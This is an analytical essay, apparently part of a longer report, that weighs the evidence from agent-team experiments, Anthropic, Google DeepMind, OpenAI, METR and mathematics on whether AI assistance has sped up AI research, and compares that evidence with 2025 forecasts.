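No published experiment seems to match the first proposal exactly, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, came close. They gave up to 100 agents twelve hours on each of twelve tasks, from speeding up GPU code to writing computer-checked proofs. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N independent attempts averages roughly

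average score + standard deviation × √(2 ln N).

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 would increase the second term by only about 40%.

Agents that shared a forum did better, but only up to a certain team size. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the score dropped when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Team members copied one another, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly through a small team, but it can leave a large team with only one approach.

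The evidence for the decline is weak, with only one to five runs at each of the larger team sizes. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so some of the decline may come from a poor forum, which better parallelization technology could fix. Team organisation clearly matters. On all three tasks compared, teams of ten with one agent as manager and no forum did worse than agents working alone, because the workers had to wait for the manager.

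Small teams can gain a lot from communicating. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent agents, and five solved as many as 33. But when each agent had little computing, the independent agents did better, because communicating used up effort before it brought any benefit.

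Two other experiments used problems close to the one Trammell suggested. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, asked agents to improve a program that trains a small language model in five minutes. Four independent agents did no better than one with the same total budget. A communicating team did better when the researchers periodically erased its memory except for its best solution. It reduced the model's prediction error to 0.961 bits per byte, compared with 0.980 for the others. The experiment held cost fixed, not time, so it doesn't measure how much sooner a larger team would finish. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams that divided a similar problem among themselves accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent accepted none in 100. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting score, and the teams' final result was only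 about half a per cent better than the single agent's best attempt.

The largest test, *Agensh* (2026), had agents recreate existing software in six hours. On the document converter pandoc, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' passed 51%, and 1,024 agents' passed 55%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 after that. Extra agents still helped at a thousand, but recreating a known program is probably easier to divide up than discovering something new. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to the results of one to eight agents working for up to 72 hours. The fit was close, but the formula was set to reach a perfect score with unlimited agents, so it could not have revealed a lower limit.

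Wang and colleagues also gave every agent its own working environment, so larger teams probably had more computing power for tests. That suits an experiment on how many agents can work together. But a company with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them among its agents, and its largest teams might stop improving sooner.

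## Has research sped up where AI already does much of the work?

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so both companies are already trying out, on a small scale, the increase in research labour that the forecasts assume. Comparing their results with the predictions means keeping three measures apart:

- Output per person is how much work each researcher or engineer gets done. It indicates how far AI has multiplied research labour.
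- Software progress leaves out any gain from more or better hardware.
- Overall capability is how well the best models do across many tasks. It depends on software and on the amount of computing.

Output per researcher can rise much more than the pace of capability progress. If AI makes every researcher four times as productive and the labour exponent, λ, is 0.3, software progress runs 1.5 times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, capability improves only about 1.3 times as fast.

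### What eight times the code is worth

The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged (added to the company's shared code) stayed about the same for the company's first four years. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, compared with a few per cent before the company's coding agent came out in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

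In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, a model they had before its release, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower, since many of them may not have thought carefully about the question.

Self-reports of speedup have been wrong before. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

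Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but someone then has to work out what the code is worth. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) did this with a standard economic formula:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is how many times more code people write, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done, even if AI helps only with code.

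This version assumes that code and other work, such as thinking and writing, are moderately good substitutes. Kwa found that changing the assumption makes little difference:

- If they are poor substitutes, extra code is soon of little use and people move on to other work. They would write eight times the code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster, while they spent 17% of their time on it. Their uplift is 2.75.
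- If they are good substitutes, people spend 83% of their time coding. AI then has to make coding only 4.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.91.

The answers are close partly by luck, because the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when M is near e² (about 7.4), as 8 is.

The answer is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixed at a half for simplicity. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. By a rough estimate, developers in METR's early trial wrote 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Kwa's central estimate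 is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with it.

A company's progress speeds up by less than its researchers do, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. So Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, even though its staff felt several times more productive.

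Anthropic has also seen work pile up at other stages. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. The same rule limits how much faster research can go.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

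By the autumn of 2026, the overall capability of Anthropic's models was also improving faster. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that progress was running at about twice its historical pace, based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the change, which gives the figure of 1.7 for AI alone.

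That is more than several well-informed people expected. In the spring, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted the staff's fourfold figure and preferred Greenblatt's estimate that AI had raised labour productivity 1.6-fold. Todd thought this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

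They may have underestimated how much labour AI was adding, or how much progress responds to labour. The two errors would affect a forecast differently. The table works backwards from the 1.7, assuming it is correct. Todd's figures imply an exponent of about 0.39 on labour.

| Rule for turning labour into pace | Labour needed for a speedup of 1.7 | Speedup from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
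| Exponent of 0.39 (from Todd's figures) | 3.9 times | 14 |
| Exponent of 0.55 (Greenblatt's rule) | 2.6 times | 42 |
| Ceiling of 2 (ρ of −1, equal weights) | 5.7 times | 2 |

Anthropic's staff reported roughly the labour gain in the top row, and Kwa's central estimate is close to the gain in the middle row. A gain of 5.7 would be surprising but is hard to rule out, since AI improved between the spring surveys and October. So even if a speedup of 1.7 were measured correctly, we couldn't tell whether full automation would make progress twice or forty times as fast. We could tell which row is right if labour increased much more, or if we had a reliable measurement of the increase that has already happened.

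The 1.7 is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the overall acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly have clear answers, so they may not reflect messier work. The public can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

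A single large improvement can also look like a faster pace. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models and cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, and Todd thought Anthropic might simply have trained a much bigger model than usual. Mowshowitz writes that the unreleased models METR included rule out a single jump at Mythos with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, though someone could argue for that from the public models alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's chart well. On that reading, part of the 1.9 was a one-time gain, and the lasting change in pace was smaller.

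In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

### No change at Google DeepMind, then a major factor

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

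By late November the company's account was different. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company released several models in those weeks, and something may have changed during that time. But the October report is better evidence about the period it covers, because it was based on a measured trend, while the later remark came from an interview.

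The two companies therefore had similar shares of AI-written code but different results. A forecast of the speedup based only on that share would have been wrong about at least one of them.

Capability can also accelerate because people change their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures by April 2026. The best explanation it found was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and whose scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, before AI wrote much of the code at these companies. Someone looking only at capability scores could easily have attributed the acceleration to automated research.

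The same episode gives some support to the view that AI research was short of ideas, since one change of approach raised the pace as much as METR thinks AI has. But companies also began using much more computing power to train the models on problems with checkable answers, and to run them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

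### A sharp fall in OpenAI's prediction error

OpenAI has published evidence closer to the training process. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. *Log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that this number is central to understanding AI progress and released the company's record of it.

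*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The comparison looks dramatic partly because the earlier period was so slow. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's pretraining then hardly improved for nearly three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. One of the 2026 models reached about 0.76. Between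 GPT-4's release in March 2023 and that model, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the slow pace that METR used for comparison.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw offers an explanation that does not depend on AI having helped with the research. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and use newly available computing power that it had not yet put into a large pretraining run. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

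If gw is right, the fall in loss is a real example of a backlog clearing all at once. It would also show that a group of researchers of ordinary size can produce a burst of progress. Anyone who measured progress only in 2026 would greatly overestimate how fast the same group could continue.

More computing could also account for part of the fall, whether or not there was a backlog. Loss drops when a company trains a larger model on more data, even with the same methods, so a chart of loss against time does not separate software progress from spending. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing, gains should shrink as models grow. A steady increase in computing alone would therefore not explain a sudden break, though a large one-off increase might.

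There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which affects the scores unless someone corrects for it. But that change came in 2024, so it would distort the flat part of the curve more than the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

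A seven-times-faster fall in loss, whatever its cause, does not mean that models improve seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

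The two measures disagreed again in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two indices of overall capability stayed on theirs. In a December note, METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Software flaws, theorems and faster programs

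AI companies keep much of their research secret, so in August 2026 METR looked for faster discovery in fields with public records. Cunningham and a colleague, Nate Rush, collected data on software security flaws, mathematics, and *optimisation* (finding more efficient programs and algorithms for a fixed job) to see whether the pace of discovery changed around the start of 2026.

| Public record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
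|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Flaws disclosed in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | no acceleration |

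Discovery of security flaws had clearly sped up, but its practical importance had increased less, because the number of flaws that attackers exploited grew much more slowly. In mathematics, the number of papers had risen sharply in some areas, but METR found it hard to judge the papers' value. None of the seven optimisation records showed a clear acceleration.

METR offered four possible reasons for the differences. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws. Some kinds of problem may suit AI better. Companies may keep their optimisation discoveries secret. Some of the records may be too poor to show a change.

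AI companies plausibly keep some research gains secret, because an efficient algorithm is valuable to a competitor. But the gains they have announced often make only a small difference to the whole system. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, sped up one important calculation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

Two of the records come from contests in training AI models quickly, so they are the nearest public equivalent to AI research. In the NanoGPT contest, METR found five improvements credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Progress had been more regular since September 2025, which could reflect uncredited AI help. In the other contest, for a small image-recognition network, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but past improvements by people had been as large.

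Waiting for experiments can't explain these results, because a two-second run can be repeated with almost no delay. Low spending doesn't convincingly explain the NanoGPT results either. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had already used a lot of computing to have AI work on NanoGPT, with little result.

A better explanation may be that these records were already hard to beat. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. People who have worked on a contest for years have already found the easy improvements, and a model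 can't set a record just by doing quickly what experts could do anyway. If so, the records are evidence about β, which describes how fast ideas get harder to find, rather than about λ.

One of METR's seven optimisation records, the *matrix multiplication exponent*, has since fallen sharply. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 lowered the best known value by 0.0024, to about 2.371. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). AI lowered the value about fifty times as much as those six improvements combined, and the proof also shows that it can't be lowered further.

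METR had counted the exponent as optimisation because it concerns the efficiency of an algorithm. But finding it required a proof rather than training a model or timing a program, so it is more like the mathematical problems, where AI has since had its greatest success.

### What abundant thinking did for mathematics

Mathematics is the closest available example of a field limited by ideas. Its open problems are public, its researchers need few machines, and a proof found today would usually have been valid fifty years ago. If AI research is also limited by ideas, mathematics should indicate what happens when AI adds a large amount of thinking to such a field.

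In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. This pace was at least 70 times the average for those 34 years, and 16 times that of the best single year, when people resolved four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (exceptions to proposed rules) made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. So the AI results did not come just from searching for counterexamples, a task that might suit a fast machine.

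This is strong evidence that a field can have a large backlog of feasible discoveries, and that enough good thinking can clear much of it quickly. But we can't use it to calculate λ for mathematics without knowing how many mathematicians the AI systems were equivalent to, and a system that solves a problem no person could solve isn't equivalent to any number of people. The pace on this list also can't last, because at 32 problems every six months, the other 68 would be solved in just over a year. Mathematics would still have plenty of open questions, but perhaps fewer that people had stated precisely and worked on for decades.

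Researchers check ideas differently in mathematics than in AI training. A person or a program can check every step of a finished proof, and the theorem holds for numbers of any size. A thousand AI mathematicians can each finish a proof without sharing equipment, but AI researchers have to share chips to test their ideas, sometimes in large models.

Mathematicians had also already chosen the problems and knew that a proof would be valuable, whereas no list of open problems in 2007 included the Transformer. METR makes a related point about discoveries that seem to need no expertise. In Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. People still used a great deal of expertise to select the problem, train the model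 and check the result.

Some AI research is more like mathematics. Making code run faster on a chip has a clear goal and a quick test, and a theory that correctly predicted how a design would behave at large scale would save many experiments. The Anthropic Institute's argument that most progress comes between the rare breakthroughs also implies that many tasks are well defined. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI will bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Since he puts those advances in the future, the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 probably came more from other causes.

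### Forecasts from 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute before most of this happened. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting other events, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

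The study measured progress by effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). It defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The forecasters thought faster growth in physical computing was unlikely, and improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

The superforecasters and experts also said how their forecasts would change if AI became better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The experts gave a threefold acceleration better-than-even odds only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. So they did not expect even very capable research assistants to make such an acceleration likely, which fits the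 view that progress also depends on computing power or on the research tasks that AI still can't do.

The evidence from Anthropic matches their expectation about computing, since METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But OpenAI's sharpest change came in pretraining, which does not match their expectation about training.

Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration is below the threshold of three, but the two figures have different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress. If progress in that period was, for example, 1.5 times as fast as from 2018 to 2024, the recent pace would be about 2.9 times the 2018–2024 pace. This calculation assumes that each point on the capability index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, which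 is only a rough approximation.

The forecasters' odds now look low, though one company's results aren't conclusive. The pace would also have to last two years, and Anthropic's acceleration began only in October 2025. A one-time jump at Mythos, or a backlog like the one gw describes at OpenAI, could make the first year very fast, but progress could still fall short by the end of the second.
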